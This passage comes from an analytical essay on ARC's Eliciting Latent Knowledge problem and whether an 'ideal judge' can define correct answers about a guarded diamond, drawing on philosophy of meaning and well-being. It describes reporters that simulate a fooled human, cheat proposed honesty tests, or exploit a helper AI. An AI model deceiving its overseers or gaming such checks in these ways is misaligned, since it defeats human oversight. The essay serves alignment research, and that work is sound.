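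ARC avoids much of the trouble by asking why something looks as it does. Suppose the camera shows people living happily. They may look happy because they are healthy and safe and the camera works. Or the camera might be pointing at a moving picture, the people might be actors or automata, or tiny computers might be controlling some of their neurons. In each of these other cases, the scene looks normal only because someone worked to make it look that way. A moving picture could show almost anything, so somebody must have chosen to make it show happy people.

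A reporter doesn't have to explain how the deception works. As with Bob's random number, Christiano and colleagues would accept "it just happened by chance", but they would not accept the ordinary explanation when it was false. For example, people assume that Bob says Paris is the capital of France because he learned it in school. If a machine has replaced that part of his brain and computes the answer, that explanation is unambiguously wrong.

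One can keep asking where the strawberry came from. It may have come from a plant, which may have grown from a seed of an earlier plant. If the chain leads back to a plant that existed before the AI did anything strange, the ordinary explanation is true. If the AI assembled the fruit from atoms, the chain breaks, and the owner can learn that something unusual happened without anyone having to decide what counts as a strawberry.

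ARC thus replaces questions that may need a ruling with questions that people can investigate, though it still relies on some human standards. In the AI's terms, the fields that make up the chair change constantly, even when nobody touches it. "Nothing has happened to it" is true only by the human standard of what counts as something happening to a chair. But that standard gives a clear answer when someone has swapped the chair or taken the diamond.

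### Do human concepts have a true boundary?

The borderline cases leave open whether questions about unfamiliar situations already have right answers for a reporter to find. *Implications of automated ontology identification*, an essay written in response to ARC's report, led to a dispute about this. The essay considers a method that finds a reporter by learning from a limited set of easy cases, such as plans that use only one of the vault's actuators. The reporter must never say "yes" when the true answer is "no", and it must say "yes" in at least one case outside the easy set.

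Any such "yes" is guaranteed to be true, so people can add the new case to the training data and run the method again. The essay argues that if they could always find a predictor whose internal computations were useful enough, this process could stop only when the reporter was right about every case. It concedes that the process might never reach that point. One reader gave the example of a method for classifying essays that could keep improving forever by accepting one more blank space at the end of an easy essay each time, and never learn to classify a hard one.

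The essay does not prove that such a method is impossible, but argues that it is implausible. People extend their concepts to new situations according to their goals, and a set of plain answers about diamonds contains no information about those goals. For example, the organizers of a paragliding event distinguished between licensed and unlicensed pilots, but then a very experienced pilot arrived from another country without a local license. The organizers could sensibly have classified this pilot in more than one way, and they chose the one that suited their purposes.

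Several readers thought the problem was the assumption that every case has a true answer. One wrote that assuming a true boundary already assumes that someone has completed our intuitions about diamonds, which is "the whole ball game". This reader thought the boundary doesn't have to cover every case. If someone takes the diamond apart molecule by molecule and puts it back together, the reporter can answer that the question is ambiguous. A planner whose goal is to keep the diamond safe can choose a plan for which the answer is clearly "yes" and leave the strange cases undecided. Another reader pointed out that the essay first discarded ambiguous cases, such as a diamond ground to dust, but then seemed to let them back in when it drew its conclusion.

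The defense of the essay in the comments was that without any true boundary, there would be no fact about whether the reporter's answers were right, and so no safety guarantee. That is a good reply to someone who thinks human concepts have no true boundary anywhere, but it is weaker against the view that the boundary is partial, because a guarantee can cover the clear cases and leave out the rest.

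The harder problem for a partial boundary is knowing where the clear cases end. Readers suggested that a system could notice when a case differs too much from its training data. In the paragliding example, if every pilot in the data had both a license and experience, or neither, the system could refuse to classify someone who had only one. The essay's defender answered with the example of a surgical plan that would turn a dog into its mirror image, molecule by molecule. The dog would seem healthy but would soon starve, because its body could not use any food on Earth. A mirror-image diamond, by contrast, would be as good as the original. On this view, a system must know what people value in dogs and diamonds to tell which of these changes goes too far.

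Another objection was that the easy cases can't contain enough information. Two concepts may give the same answers in every easy case but different answers in a new one, so a perfectly safe method would have to refuse to say "yes" in the new case. The defender replied that this argument would also rule out learning to tell cats from dogs, and that people often grasp one another's concepts from a few examples. The objection is still stronger against the essay's method than against learning in general, because people and ordinary classifiers make mistakes, while the essay's method must never wrongly say "yes".

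The two readings explain undecided cases differently. If the judge detects an existing boundary, something about how people use the word must determine which of the two concepts they meant. If her verdict draws the boundary, an undecided case has no answer until someone specifies what she would say, and her values can legitimately affect that answer. This second, constitutive reading seems to fit the foreign pilot better, because the organizers had to decide how to treat a case their categories had not anticipated.

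The mirror-image dog is partly like the pilot and partly like the diamond, because the judge may get to decide whether to call it healthy but not whether it will be able to eat. A reporter could answer the question about food without knowing anything about the owner's values. The owner would have to ask it, though, and someone who had never heard of mirror-image molecules would probably ask only whether the dog was healthy.

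## What the definition must require of the judge

To answer questions about the transistor attack, the ideal judge has to learn how the predictor represents the world, which might take her thousands of years. In that time, her words might drift in meaning, or somebody might manipulate her without her noticing. If the definition counts her verdict as correct regardless of such changes, it also counts any errors they cause as correct. The definition therefore has to specify what she must be like when she answers, without assuming the answers she is there to provide.

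### Keeping the meanings of the words

A judge can give a true answer to a question the owner did not ask. ARC noticed this danger in imitative generalization, where the search might select a picture of the world that keeps a variable for diamonds but changes what the variable means. In a footnote, Christiano and colleagues call this change just as bad as losing the variable, or worse if the person doesn't notice it.

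This could easily happen, because the search mainly rewards accurate predictions of video. Suppose the new picture has a variable labelled "diamond" that tracks whether the camera will show a diamond. This variable predicts the video even when somebody fakes the footage, while a variable that tracked the stone itself would need help from other variables. A judge who has adopted the new picture can follow every step of the transistor attack and still say that the diamond is in the room. That sentence is true in her language, so she is neither confused nor lying. Under the ideal-judge definition, "yes" is then the correct answer to the owner's question, and any reporter that simulates her answers correctly too. The meaning of "safe" could drift in the same way, to something like "will look unharmed on every recording".

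The usual repair resembles the one that keeps tomatoes red after surgery on everyone's eyes. It ties the definition to the concepts people have now, which philosophers call rigidifying it. If everyone started calling glass "diamond" tomorrow, glass still wouldn't be diamond in today's sense of the word. For the judge, whom we can leave outside the situation she is asked about, the definition becomes

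a is a correct answer to q in x ⇔ the judge would give a as her answer to q as the owner means it now.

The judge can learn any number of new concepts, as long as she keeps her old ones and uses them to answer. People often do this, as when an astronomer says that the sun has gone down without believing that it moves around the Earth.

But something has to determine what the owner means now by "diamond." Samples do this better than her readiness to call things diamonds, which can't settle the matter because she would call a good fake a diamond too. If samples set the meaning, a diamond is anything with the same underlying nature as the stones that jewelers have already tested. This excludes both the fake and the picture on the screen, and it works well for diamonds because they have a characteristic crystal structure. Rooms and safety have no such structure, so the judge would have to go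 by how people use the words.

The way people have used a word may not settle whether it applies to a new case. In 2005, astronomers announced the discovery of Eris, an icy body about the size of Pluto. Suppose someone had asked an ideal judge whether Eris was a planet in the sense the word had in 2004. Past use didn't decide the matter, and in 2006 astronomers had to vote on a definition, which excluded both Eris and Pluto. A judge who said yes or no would have been adding to the concept, not reporting what it already covered. ARC's example of a strawberry that an AI has built from atoms raises the same difficulty.

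The definition doesn't have to produce an answer in such cases. In the discussion of *Against utilitarianism*, an online summary and critique of a paper on well-being, one reader points out that a good definition of "bald" should not call one head bald and the next one not bald when they have nearly the same amount of hair. The reader suggests that if some well-informed versions of a person would recommend one life and some another, neither life is better for her. The same idea works for the vault. Let K be the set of all judges who fit the description and keep the owner's present concepts. Then

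a is a correct answer to q in x ⇔ every judge in K would give a.

If the judges in K disagree, the question has no correct answer, and a good reporter would tell the owner so. The judges would disagree about Eris but presumably not about a diamond in a thief's bag.

Rigidifying can therefore meet the requirement for the clear cases, which are the ones ARC cares about. But a unanimity rule is fragile, because if someone has deceived even one judge in K about memory chips, her "yes" makes a clear case of theft count as unsettled.

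### Keeping her thinking uncorrupted

ARC discusses corrupted thinking in relation to people's goals, not correct answers. Christiano and colleagues sketch a scheme to show how the narrow version of ELK might be enough to guide a powerful AI. In it, a person uses a reporter's answers to decide whom to trust with her decisions. By default she picks a version of herself from the near future, after checking, for example, that this version has eaten and is unharmed. Her delegate picks another delegate, and the chain continues until it reaches people wise enough to evaluate the distant future. The last delegate resembles an ideal judge who has had time to learn, and the thinking of both can be corrupted in the same ways.

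In ARC's main example, a person watches a ten-second advertisement that a brilliant marketer has chosen to increase the number of paperclips in the world. Five years later, she decides that paperclips are wonderful and devotes her time to making them. She can review her reasoning and find nothing wrong with it. If her considered opinion sets the standard, the marketer helped her.

A similar thing could happen to the vault's judge. If one of her textbooks on memory chips came from someone who wanted thefts to go unreported, she might finish her studies certain that no attack could work the way this one does. She would then say the diamond is in the room, and a reporter that simulated her would be correct by definition.

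ARC doesn't expect a reporter that solves the narrow version of ELK to answer whether anyone has manipulated the judge. Such a reporter could tell people whether the happy humans on camera are alive, but it could not distinguish random noise from a clever plan that works for reasons people don't understand, because ARC allows it to describe both as chance.

ARC instead relies on manipulation being rare unless somebody arranges it. Suppose that before the person saw the advertisement, she could have watched any of a thousand advertisements and had no strong preference between them. In 999 cases, the later version of her thinks that filling the world with paperclips would be bad, and only the version who saw the marketer's choice disagrees. She can reject the odd conclusion by giving more weight to the typical one, without knowing how the manipulation worked or even that it happened.

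To make the comparison, the AI has to predict how things would have gone otherwise. That is fairly easy for its own choices, since it may already plan by considering many possible actions. It is much harder for the marketer's choices, because the AI must work out what else the marketer might have done and where each option would have led. Christiano and colleagues think this could remain an open problem even after someone has solved ELK.

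They also describe a case in which the comparison gives the wrong result. Suppose people can reason properly only in air of roughly the composition and pressure they are used to. In slightly different air they feel fine at first but go mad so slowly that an observer would not notice. An AI that compared many possible atmospheres would find that people go mad in most of them, so it would treat ordinary air as the exception and accept the mad people's conclusions. The unusual verdict here comes from the only people who can still reason properly, rather than from manipulation as in the advertisement case.

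ARC suggests presuming that the typical conclusion is right but letting other considerations override it, such as a particular situation being the most similar to those in which people have always lived. ARC doesn't want to favor whatever would have happened by default, because that may include a marketer's influence. It thinks any fast-changing society would face this problem, and hopes that slow, cautious change would be enough.

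An ideal-judge definition has to specify which judges count. Similarity to the past helps least with the judge the definition most needs, one who has spent thousands of years learning to think in a machine's terms. Nobody has ever done this, so no version of that study resembles ordinary human life. One could break the study into short steps, each much like the one before, as ARC does with its chain of delegates. Christiano and colleagues concede that small errors at each step could add up, but reply that people already run this risk whenever they make choices that shape who they will be tomorrow.

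A description could partly meet the requirement by excluding known poisons, known tricks and strange air. It is harder to exclude influences nobody has thought of without requiring the judge to be free of anything that would lead her to the wrong answer.

### Whether one person could take it all in

Even if nobody interferes with the judge, learning so much may make her unsuitable. Philosophers have argued about this in debates over full-information theories of well-being, according to which the best life for a person is the one she would want if she knew everything relevant. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, illustrates the ordinary thought behind these theories with a thirsty man who stops wanting to drink what is in his glass when he learns that it is poison.

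Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, discusses Richard Brandt's version, in which a thing is good if a person would desire it after "cognitive psychotherapy". In this process, the person repeatedly and vividly pictures every available fact that could affect his desires. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, recalls that he, Velleman, Loeb and Connie Rosati all doubted that anyone could get an accurate picture of every life open to them. In one of Sobel's examples, a fully informed person would have to experience many possible first kisses to know what each would be like, but only one can be her first.

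Sobel makes the fullest attack in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), and a LessWrong essay co-written by crazy88 lays out its four objections. First, a person's outlook changes over the years, so she has many idealized versions, and they may give conflicting advice. Second, if she samples every life with her memory wiped in between, the memories that return at the end may feel quite unlike the lives as she lived them. Third, the process might drive her insane. Fourth, her idealized self, used to perfection, might conclude that her ordinary self would be better off dead, much as a person might feel about living with severe brain damage.

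*Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (Rosati, 1995) describes the ideal behind these theories as a bird's-eye view that takes in the viewpoint of every life a person might lead. Norlin's (1995) review of the paper reports two of Rosati's objections to this ideal. First, the wishes of an adviser with this view may carry no authority for the person she advises. She needs empathy to understand how blunt remarks hurt that person's friends, but a person who lacks empathy may see no reason to care what an empathetic adviser wants. Second, Rosati doubts that such an adviser is possible. Most people can fully appreciate a life of sympathy or a life of deliberate insensitivity only if they are already a certain sort of person. Someone who could appreciate both would have to be so changeable that she had no settled character on which to base a preference for either.

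Most of these objections do not affect the vault case, where the judge has to locate a diamond and her kindness or callousness need not affect how she reads the voltages. They apply with more force to questions such as whether the people on camera are living well. They may also apply to the change of concepts. A judge who has learned to think as the predictor does can't go back to thinking as the owner did when asking the question, but the rigidified definition requires her to apply the owner's concept as the owner would.

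Several replies lower the demands on the judge. Norlin points out that Rosati's arguments apply only if "full information" means knowing everything, and that she might accept a theory that required only what the person can know. Murphy (1999) thinks a more modest requirement might avoid both Sobel's and Rosati's objections. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers Rosati's worry about authority by counting a person's ideals among her motivations. Someone who lacks empathy but wishes she had it would then have a reason to listen to the empathetic adviser. According to *Against utilitarianism*, Beaulieu also argues that a good enough memory would let one person appreciate very different viewpoints, and a thesis by Anton Tupa holds that one can assess a life accurately without adopting the viewpoint of the person living it. Tupa's reply suits the vault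 best, because knowing where a diamond is doesn't require knowing what anything feels like.

Another reply is to use many judges. The essay on LessWrong considers a parliament of versions of a person who have developed differently and who vote and bargain with one another. Each member lives only one life, so nobody needs amnesia, and the votes settle conflicts between the versions. But ARC's problem with the atmosphere arises here too, because if most of the possible lives would drive the person mad, a parliament chosen at random would produce what the essay calls "a vote by the mad".

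*Against utilitarianism* goes further and rejects the assumption that the judge must never make a mistake, arguing that this assumption would defeat every moral theory. For instance, an agent might have to decide whether to defuse a bomb that will explode if a certain computer program ever stops, and no general method can determine for every program whether it will stop. If judges can make mistakes, Sobel's objections are much weaker.

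Whether this reply is available depends on whether the judge is used to find the correct answer or to define it. Crazy88's essay is about coherent extrapolated volition, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. The essay treats this as a way of finding out what people value, so reasonable accuracy is enough. A theory that defines value by an ideal adviser has to give a plausible answer in every case. The ideal-judge definition has to meet the same requirement, because it counts the judge's answer as correct even when the judge is mistaken.

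### Describing her without assuming the answer

The simplest way to exclude drifting words, poisoned textbooks and bad air is to define the judge as whoever would get the answer right, but this makes the definition circular. An answer is then correct if and only if someone who gives correct answers would give it, which is true but doesn't help the owner learn anything about her diamond.

An empty definition also can't rule anything out. A developer who has trained the ordinary human simulator could claim that it matches the ideal judge perfectly. To refute the claim, a critic would need to know what the ideal judge would say about the transistor attack, and could learn that only by finding out whether the diamond is gone.

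A comment on crazy88's essay makes the point with chess. A philosophy student advises a programmer to have the program play good moves, defined as wise and well-informed moves that will not later prove to be bad. The programmer cannot use this definition. A useful one starts from a test that a computer can apply to a position to see whether someone has won, then searches through the moves and countermoves that lead to such positions. No computer is fast enough to complete the search, but the definition still tells programmers what to approximate. An ideal judge could be equally unattainable and still be useful. But while the rules of chess supply the test for a win, ELK is hard because there is no agreed test for "the diamond is in the room" that applies to the internal state of the vault's predictor.

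Two of Wright's tests require the description of the judge to be substantial and independent of the facts she judges, which rules out "whoever would get the answer right". "A person who knows where every object in the building is" is substantial, because we could spell out what she knows by listing each object and its location. But it fails the independence test, because that list would include the diamond's location, which is one of the facts she judges.

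Independence also causes trouble for the requirements about meaning and corruption. Defining "uncorrupted" as "not led into error" assumes that we know which verdicts are errors. We could instead define it by the judge's circumstances, such as having breathed ordinary air and seen no advertisements. That definition is independent, but it doesn't guarantee that she is right. Similarly, we can't say that she has kept the owner's concept of a diamond without knowing which unfamiliar situations the concept covers. The definition was supposed to settle that question when the predictor's model has no variable for diamonds.

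Saul Kripke pressed a similar objection against theories of meaning in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Imagine someone who has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. Asked for 68 + 57, she says 125. A skeptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant "quus", where

x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

All her past sums fit both functions, much as both of ARC's reporters fit the training data. On a dispositional theory, she means plus because she is disposed to answer 125. But she is also disposed to make mistakes, such as forgetting to carry a digit, and she would die before she finished adding two sufficiently long numbers. The theory therefore has to rely on what she would say with unlimited time and memory. Kripke replies that nobody knows what a person with such a brain would say, and that she might go insane. If we stipulate that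 she would carry out her intention to add, we have assumed that she means plus.

Paul Boghossian extended the objection in *The Rule-Following Considerations* (1989). What people believe about one thing depends on what else they believe. Someone who sees a currawong, a black Australian bird with white markings, may take it for a magpie because she thinks magpies look like that, or because she thinks no other birds live nearby. To guarantee that she judges correctly, a list of good conditions would have to exclude every background belief that could mislead her, and the list of such beliefs is endless. The vault's judge could also be misled by any number of beliefs, such as that memory chips never fail or that the camera is showing a different room. We could sum up the list by requiring her to have no false beliefs that bear on the diamond's location, but then the description would no longer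 be independent.

Jerry Fodor answered Kripke by comparing such theories to the laws of ideal gases. Physicists rely on these laws without knowing everything that would happen if molecules really were perfectly elastic points, so perhaps nobody needs to know exactly what an ideal adder would be like. This is a good defense of idealization in general, but it helps the ideal judge less. Real gases behave more like ideal ones as their pressure falls, so physicists can test the laws by lowering the pressure. Judges don't improve so smoothly. The vault's judge remained almost sure that there had been no theft until a single fact about transistors changed her mind. Anyone who had watched her improve until then would have expected the ideal judge to say that the diamond was in the room.

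### Why idealize at all?

*Why We Need to Idealize Ethics* (2006), an essay on a philosophy blog, gives one reason for improving the judge in the case of morality. If an action is wrong for you whenever you disapprove of it, you can never be mistaken about right and wrong, so you have nothing to learn and no reason to reflect. Likewise, if the owner's present opinion determined where her diamond was, she could never lose it without knowing.

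David Enoch asked in *Why Idealize?* (2005) whether people who ground facts in human responses are entitled to idealize those responses. We put a fresh battery in a watch because we want it to match the time, which doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, a watch with a flat battery would be right too, and we would have no reason to replace the battery. Similarly, we have an obvious reason to improve a judge who detects the correct answer, but it is unclear why we would improve one whose verdict makes an answer correct.

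Enoch mainly criticized theories that ground a person's good or her reasons in what she desires. He argued that such theories have a natural reason to rely on her actual desires, but that doing so gives absurd results whenever she is misinformed. Idealized desires give better results, but he argued that this alone doesn't justify idealizing. He allowed an exception for theorists who admit that they are revising the ordinary notion of value rather than describing it.

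Sobel replies that the improvements can aim at a different set of facts. To find out which flavor of ice cream someone likes best, a careful tester would have the taster clean her palate between samples, vary their order and make sure she was equally hungry each time, so that she got an accurate impression of each flavor. The tester doesn't need to know which flavor the taster prefers, and could run the test blind. The taster's preference is a response to facts about what each flavor tastes like to her. Sobel says the same about larger choices. A woman who longs to marry her high school sweetheart, unaware that they would be miserable, wants the marriage as she falsely imagines it. If she knew what it would be like, any desire she still had for it would be for the marriage as it would really be.

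Sobel adds that anyone rigging a theory to give favored answers would hardly have chosen a fully informed self, because it is so hard to know what such a self would want. Enoch was not persuaded and replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

Sobel's reply seems right about ice cream, but it depends on separating the facts the taster needs to know from the verdict she gives. That separation is possible for Eris, because the judge can learn its size, its orbit and everything else about it and still have to decide whether to call it a planet. It fails for the diamond, because an accurate picture of the room already includes whether the diamond is there, which leaves the judge nothing to decide. The only reason to improve her judgment about the diamond is to make it match a fact that doesn't depend on her judgment.

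### A judge who can err or a definition that is empty

Anyone who applies the ideal-judge definition to the vault therefore faces a dilemma. They might describe the judge independently, for example as the owner, with her present concepts, breathing ordinary air and studying the predictor's internal state for ten thousand years with an agreed set of textbooks. To protect her from manipulation, they might take the majority verdict of a thousand versions of her who read the books in different orders. This description is substantial and doesn't mention where the diamond is.

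Nothing in the definition guarantees that the judge will be right. All versions of her might share a false belief about memory chips, or misread the part of the predictor's internal state that concerns the diamond. In some vault, they would then say the diamond is safe when it has been stolen and that state records the theft. A perfect simulator of this judge would give the same false answer, while the direct translator would report the theft. The simulator and the translator can therefore still give different answers, even though this judge knows far more than the viewer whom ARC's original human simulator imitated.

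A designer who learned of that vault could change the textbooks, but the reason would be that the diamond was gone, and the judge's verdict did not supply that fact. The philosopher Arthur Ripstein made the general point about idealized preferences, arguing that there are many possible idealizations and that nobody can choose between them without looking at their results, which requires an independent standard. Sobel denies that looking at the results always requires one. In this case it does, because the designer has to know that the pedestal is empty to see that the textbooks need changing.

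Alternatively, the designer could make the judge infallible by requiring whatever textbooks, air and study time would lead her to the right answer. Her simulator would then never report a stolen diamond as safe. But with only this description, the designer could not pick the right textbooks, or tell her simulator from any other reporter, without first finding out where the diamond is.

The dilemma is much less serious for questions that our present concepts don't settle. An independently described judge can't be wrong about whether Eris was a planet as the word was used in 2004, because that usage left the question open. If the owner and her reporter need a ruling, they can choose a judge and accept her answer.

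For the diamond, it seems better to describe the judge independently, admit that she can err, and try to show that she rarely does. That might be very useful to the owner. But it gives up defining the correct answer as the judge's verdict, because estimating how often she is wrong requires treating the diamond's location as separate from her verdict.

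## What the definition must require of the reporter

Suppose the owner has found a judge who is right about every vault, and a reporter that always agrees with the judge. All of the reporter's answers are correct, but it may not have reached them by reporting what the predictor knows. An interpreter at a border crossing who doesn't speak a traveler's language might guess what the traveler is saying from the stamps in their passport. If every guess is right, the officers lose nothing, yet few people would say the interpreter has translated anything. The guesses would still meet the definition of honesty used so far, which requires only that an answer match a belief, regardless of how the match came about.

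### The same function by different processes

Two programs compute the same function if they give the same output for every input. One program might add the whole numbers from 1 to n one at a time, while another calculates n(n + 1)/2. Both return 5,050 when n is 100, and their outputs match for every other n. But they are different processes, because the first produces the running totals 1, 3, 6 and 10 on its way to the answer and the second doesn't. To tell them apart, someone has to time them or examine how they work.

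*Prizes for ELK proposals*, which announced ARC's contest, describes both of ARC's reporters as maps from the predictor's Bayes net to the human's. The two maps are different functions because they give different answers about the skilled thief. If an ideal judge replaces the simulated human, the reporters may compute the same function, and then they can differ only in how they compute it.

Processes can matter even to someone who cares only about outputs. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* gives an example from number theory. The Fermat test checks whether n is prime by picking a random number a smaller than n, raising a to the power n, and dividing the result by n. If the remainder is a, then n passes. Every prime passes and nearly every other number fails, but rare exceptions, the Carmichael numbers, pass for every a.

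The smallest Carmichael number is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. A product n of different primes passes the test for every a if p − 1 divides n − 1 for each prime factor p. A prime meets this condition trivially, because its only prime factor is itself, while 561 meets it only because 2, 10 and 16 all happen to divide 560. So a number can pass the test for two different reasons, much as a camera may show a diamond because there is one or because a thief has faked the picture. Someone who used the test to search for primes with some unusual property might find only Carmichael numbers.

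Mathematicians have had tests that separate the two cases only since the 1970s. If n is prime, the only numbers whose squares leave a remainder of 1 when divided by n are 1, −1, and numbers that differ from one of these by a multiple of n. Dividing 2¹⁴⁰ by 561 leaves 67, and dividing 67² by 561 leaves 1, so 561 is not prime.

When it wrote the essay, the Alignment Research Center knew of no clearly distinct mechanisms that produce the same output but can't be efficiently told apart. It still gave only about a 20% chance that some precise version of "distinct mechanisms can always be distinguished" is both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. If the claim failed for the vault, the predictor would in some sense not know whether the diamond was there, and even a reporter trying to answer honestly couldn't do so. An ideal judge with unlimited time could still work out the answer,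 just as she could factor 561 by hand, so the ideal-judge definition would specify a correct answer that no practical reporter could give.

### What it takes for the predictor to know

For ARC, a reporter solves ELK only if it never gives an answer that the model unambiguously "knows" is worse than another. Christiano and colleagues do not formally define this knowledge, but they list features that together strongly suggest that a model has it.

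The question must be about something in the world, such as the diamond's location, that has observable effects people roughly understand, and the competing answers must be very different. The AI must also understand how people use the words in the question well enough to predict what they would say about hypothetical cases.

The other criteria concern the predictor's computation. The diamond's location must matter for predicting well. Some feature of the computation must be robustly correlated with the location, and that correlation must be causally responsible for the predictor's lower loss. In the particular case being judged, the same feature must also make the predictor do better than it would if the other answer were right.

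For example, suppose a thief covers the camera with a picture of the diamond, and the picture later tears. A feature that registers the theft lets the predictor forecast the empty pedestal behind the tear. If nobody had taken the diamond, that forecast would be wrong. Now suppose that thieves prefer rainy nights, and that another feature registers rain, which helps predict the marks wet shoes leave on the floor. The rain feature is correlated with theft, but it lowers the loss by predicting the marks. It would lower the loss just as much if theft were unrelated to rain, so it doesn't show that the predictor knows about the theft.

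ARC doesn't claim that knowledge requires all of these features, or that anyone could test for them in an arbitrary model. It uses them to decide whether a counterexample is convincing. They also describe the predictor, not the reporter. To make them a requirement on the reporter, one could add a clause to the ideal-judge definition:

the reporter answers honestly ⇔ it gives the judge's answer, and it does so because of the feature F that tracks the fact.

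To test whether the reporter gives its answer because of F, the tester has to change F while holding the predicted footage fixed, and see whether the answer changes. If the footage can change too, a human simulator can pass the test. If someone changes F from "still there" to "stolen" and lets the predictor carry on, the predicted footage may show an empty pedestal, and the human simulator will then switch its answer from yes to no.

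Even then, the clause has to require that the answer change to the right one, not just that it change. The Alignment Research Center received several contest entries that would reward reporters for being sensitive to what is happening in the world, and it found a reporter that defeats them. This reporter uses the predictor's internal state as a random seed, the starting number for a random number generator, to pick one of the possible worlds that fit the footage. Its answer can change with F, but the new answer is effectively a random choice among those worlds.

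| Reporter | Answer after F changes to "stolen" and the footage changes too | Answer after F changes but the footage stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | No | No |
| Human simulator | No | Yes |
| Random-seed reporter | No | Yes or no, by chance |
| Simulator of a judge who reads the internal state | No | No |

The simulator in the last row passes automatically, because the judge would read the altered state and change her verdict, and a reporter that matches her on every possible state must change its answer too. The new clause therefore adds no requirement for a perfect simulator of this judge, as long as "every input" includes states altered by hand.

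It does add something if the reporter has to match her only in situations that arise naturally. Suppose that in every real vault, the predictor registers a getaway car whenever it registers a theft. A reporter that looked only for the car would never make a mistake. But if a tester changed F and left the car alone, the reporter would keep giving its old answer.

To run this test, someone has to find F, which may be a complicated function of many of the predictor's variables. Finding F requires translating the predictor's state, which is what the reporter was supposed to do.

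One of Demski's ideas, which won a prize in the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) contest, avoids this by letting the reporter find F. The tester makes the smallest change to the predictor's state that alters the reporter's answer to one question, reruns everything that depends on that change, and asks a person whether the reporter's other answers are still plausible. ARC points out that a reporter could cheat by checking one fixed part of the state. If that part looks normal, the reporter simulates a human. If someone has changed it, the reporter decodes the change as a description of a hypothetical situation and simulates a human reasoning about that situation. The smallest change that alters the reporter's answer is then a change to that part of the state, and all the answers that follow sound plausible.

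### Does simulating the judge include translating?

A judge who reads the predictor's internal state must translate it before she can say anything about a diamond, and a simulation that followed her reasoning step by step would have to do the same. Such an ideal-judge simulator would therefore contain the direct translator as one stage and have whatever benefits translation brings.

This containment argument is an inference, but ARC would welcome its conclusion. In a footnote about rewarding reporters for speed, Christiano and colleagues grant that honesty may not be exactly the best policy for a reporter in training, but they would be happy to show that it is a useful one, so that the reporter with the lowest loss "at least internally specifies how to do direct translation". They think the hardest part of ELK is finding any question to which direct translation is the answer.

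ARC also sketches how developers might extract the translator. A bad reporter might contain a translator but combine it with time-saving tricks that sometimes fail. If developers knew the tricks, they could search for a translator that scored well when combined with them, then keep only the translator. Because developers usually won't know the tricks, ARC suggests having a person, with AI help, play the training game as well as she can, learning both the translation and the tricks in a form she can use. Later, developers would ask her for good answers instead of high scores. ARC thinks it plausible, but less than 50% likely, that its training penalties could be improved enough to make bad reporters rely on translation in the first place.

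*ELK Proposal* tries to make good prediction depend on translation by having the AI do some of its thinking in human terms. The Alignment Research Center considers a similar scheme, in which the predictor passes part of its work to a second AI that reasons with the human's model of the world. The predictor could exploit this helper by describing an imaginary room with a computer whose output determines what happens next. To work out what happens in the room, the helper would have to run whatever calculation the predictor needed. The predictor would then get useful computation from the human's model without saying anything true about the vault.

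The containment argument has a gap, because a simulator can predict the judge's conclusion without following the judge's steps. Christiano and colleagues describe such a shortcut. A thief first rigs the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and will carry out the theft only if nobody can detect it. At that point the predictor may not have computed whether the theft will happen, but it's already clear that a person watching the footage won't believe there was one. A reporter under pressure to answer quickly can stop there and say that the diamond is safe.

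That shortcut works because the person's belief is settled before the fact is. It fails for a judge who reads the predictor's finished state, because her verdict depends on whether the predictor concludes that the theft happens. A simulator could still use rules of thumb, for example that she nearly always says "gone" when a plan uses a certain actuator. Such a rule may be very accurate but will be wrong in some possible state, so a reporter that relies on it isn't a perfect simulator.

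Suppose a shortcut does give her verdict for every possible state. It then computes the same function as translating the state and answering the question. The extreme case is a table that lists her verdict next to each state. Looking up an entry doesn't resemble translation, although whoever compiled the table needed the translated answers.

So a perfect simulator of this judge always contains translation in the sense that it gives the answers a translator would. It contains a separate translating stage only if it copies how she thinks. ARC's plan to keep the translator and discard the rest requires something like a separate stage or at least, according to another footnote, information from which one could work out how to translate. If the judge sees only sensor readings, she is given no internal state to translate, so the containment argument doesn't apply to her.

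### A test of how the answers change

Developers could avoid searching for a translating stage if they had an outside test that bad reporters fail. Christiano's suggestion about smoothness, that a fooled person's beliefs jump when a fake becomes flawless, is a start. The Alignment Research Center awarded a prize to a version in which a thief slides a screen showing a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. The thief gets faster with each attempt, taking a second, then half a second, then a quarter, until in the tenth the screen goes up between two frames of video. The direct translator gives much the same answer for the ninth and tenth attempts, but the human simulator's answer switches from "gone" in the first nine to "still there" in the tenth, a jump that training could penalize.

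A small change is hard to define. A predictor might store its picture of the world as a list of sentences, where inserting the word "not" barely alters the state but reverses its meaning. A small change can also make a large difference to the facts themselves. For example, a tiny difference in a ball's momentum can decide where it is a few seconds later.

Christiano also considered a condition that doesn't need a measure of distance. Call his example of the real cat REAL, and the one with an empty room and a hacked camera FAKE. REAL′ and FAKE′ are the AI's descriptions of the same two situations, which c keeps apart and c* merges into REAL. Let t be a change that people can describe in words, f(t, s) the result of making it in the human's picture, and f′(t, s′) the result of making it in the AI's. A good translation should satisfy

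c(f′(t, s′)) = f(t, c(s′)).

In other words, changing the situation and then translating should give the same result as translating first and then changing it.

For example, let t be "switch off anything that is feeding the camera a false image", and start from FAKE′. If t is applied to the AI's picture first, the camera shows an empty room, and c translates this as an empty room. If c translates first, the result is FAKE, and applying t to that also leaves an empty room, so the two routes agree. With c*, applying t first also gives an empty room, because that is what the camera now shows. But translating first gives REAL, where there is nothing to switch off, so the cat stays. The routes disagree, so the test detects that c* is simulating a fooled human.

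An ideal-judge simulator would pass the test if the judge reads the predictor's state and translates it correctly, because her translation is then c. The test could not distinguish this simulator from the direct translator. A simulator of a judge who can err might do worse. She might study for ten thousand years and still misunderstand one attack on memory chips. She would then treat the fake footage from that attack as real, and switching off the hack would expose her just as it exposed the fooled human. But the testers would have to try the change on that particular attack, which they may understand no better than she does.

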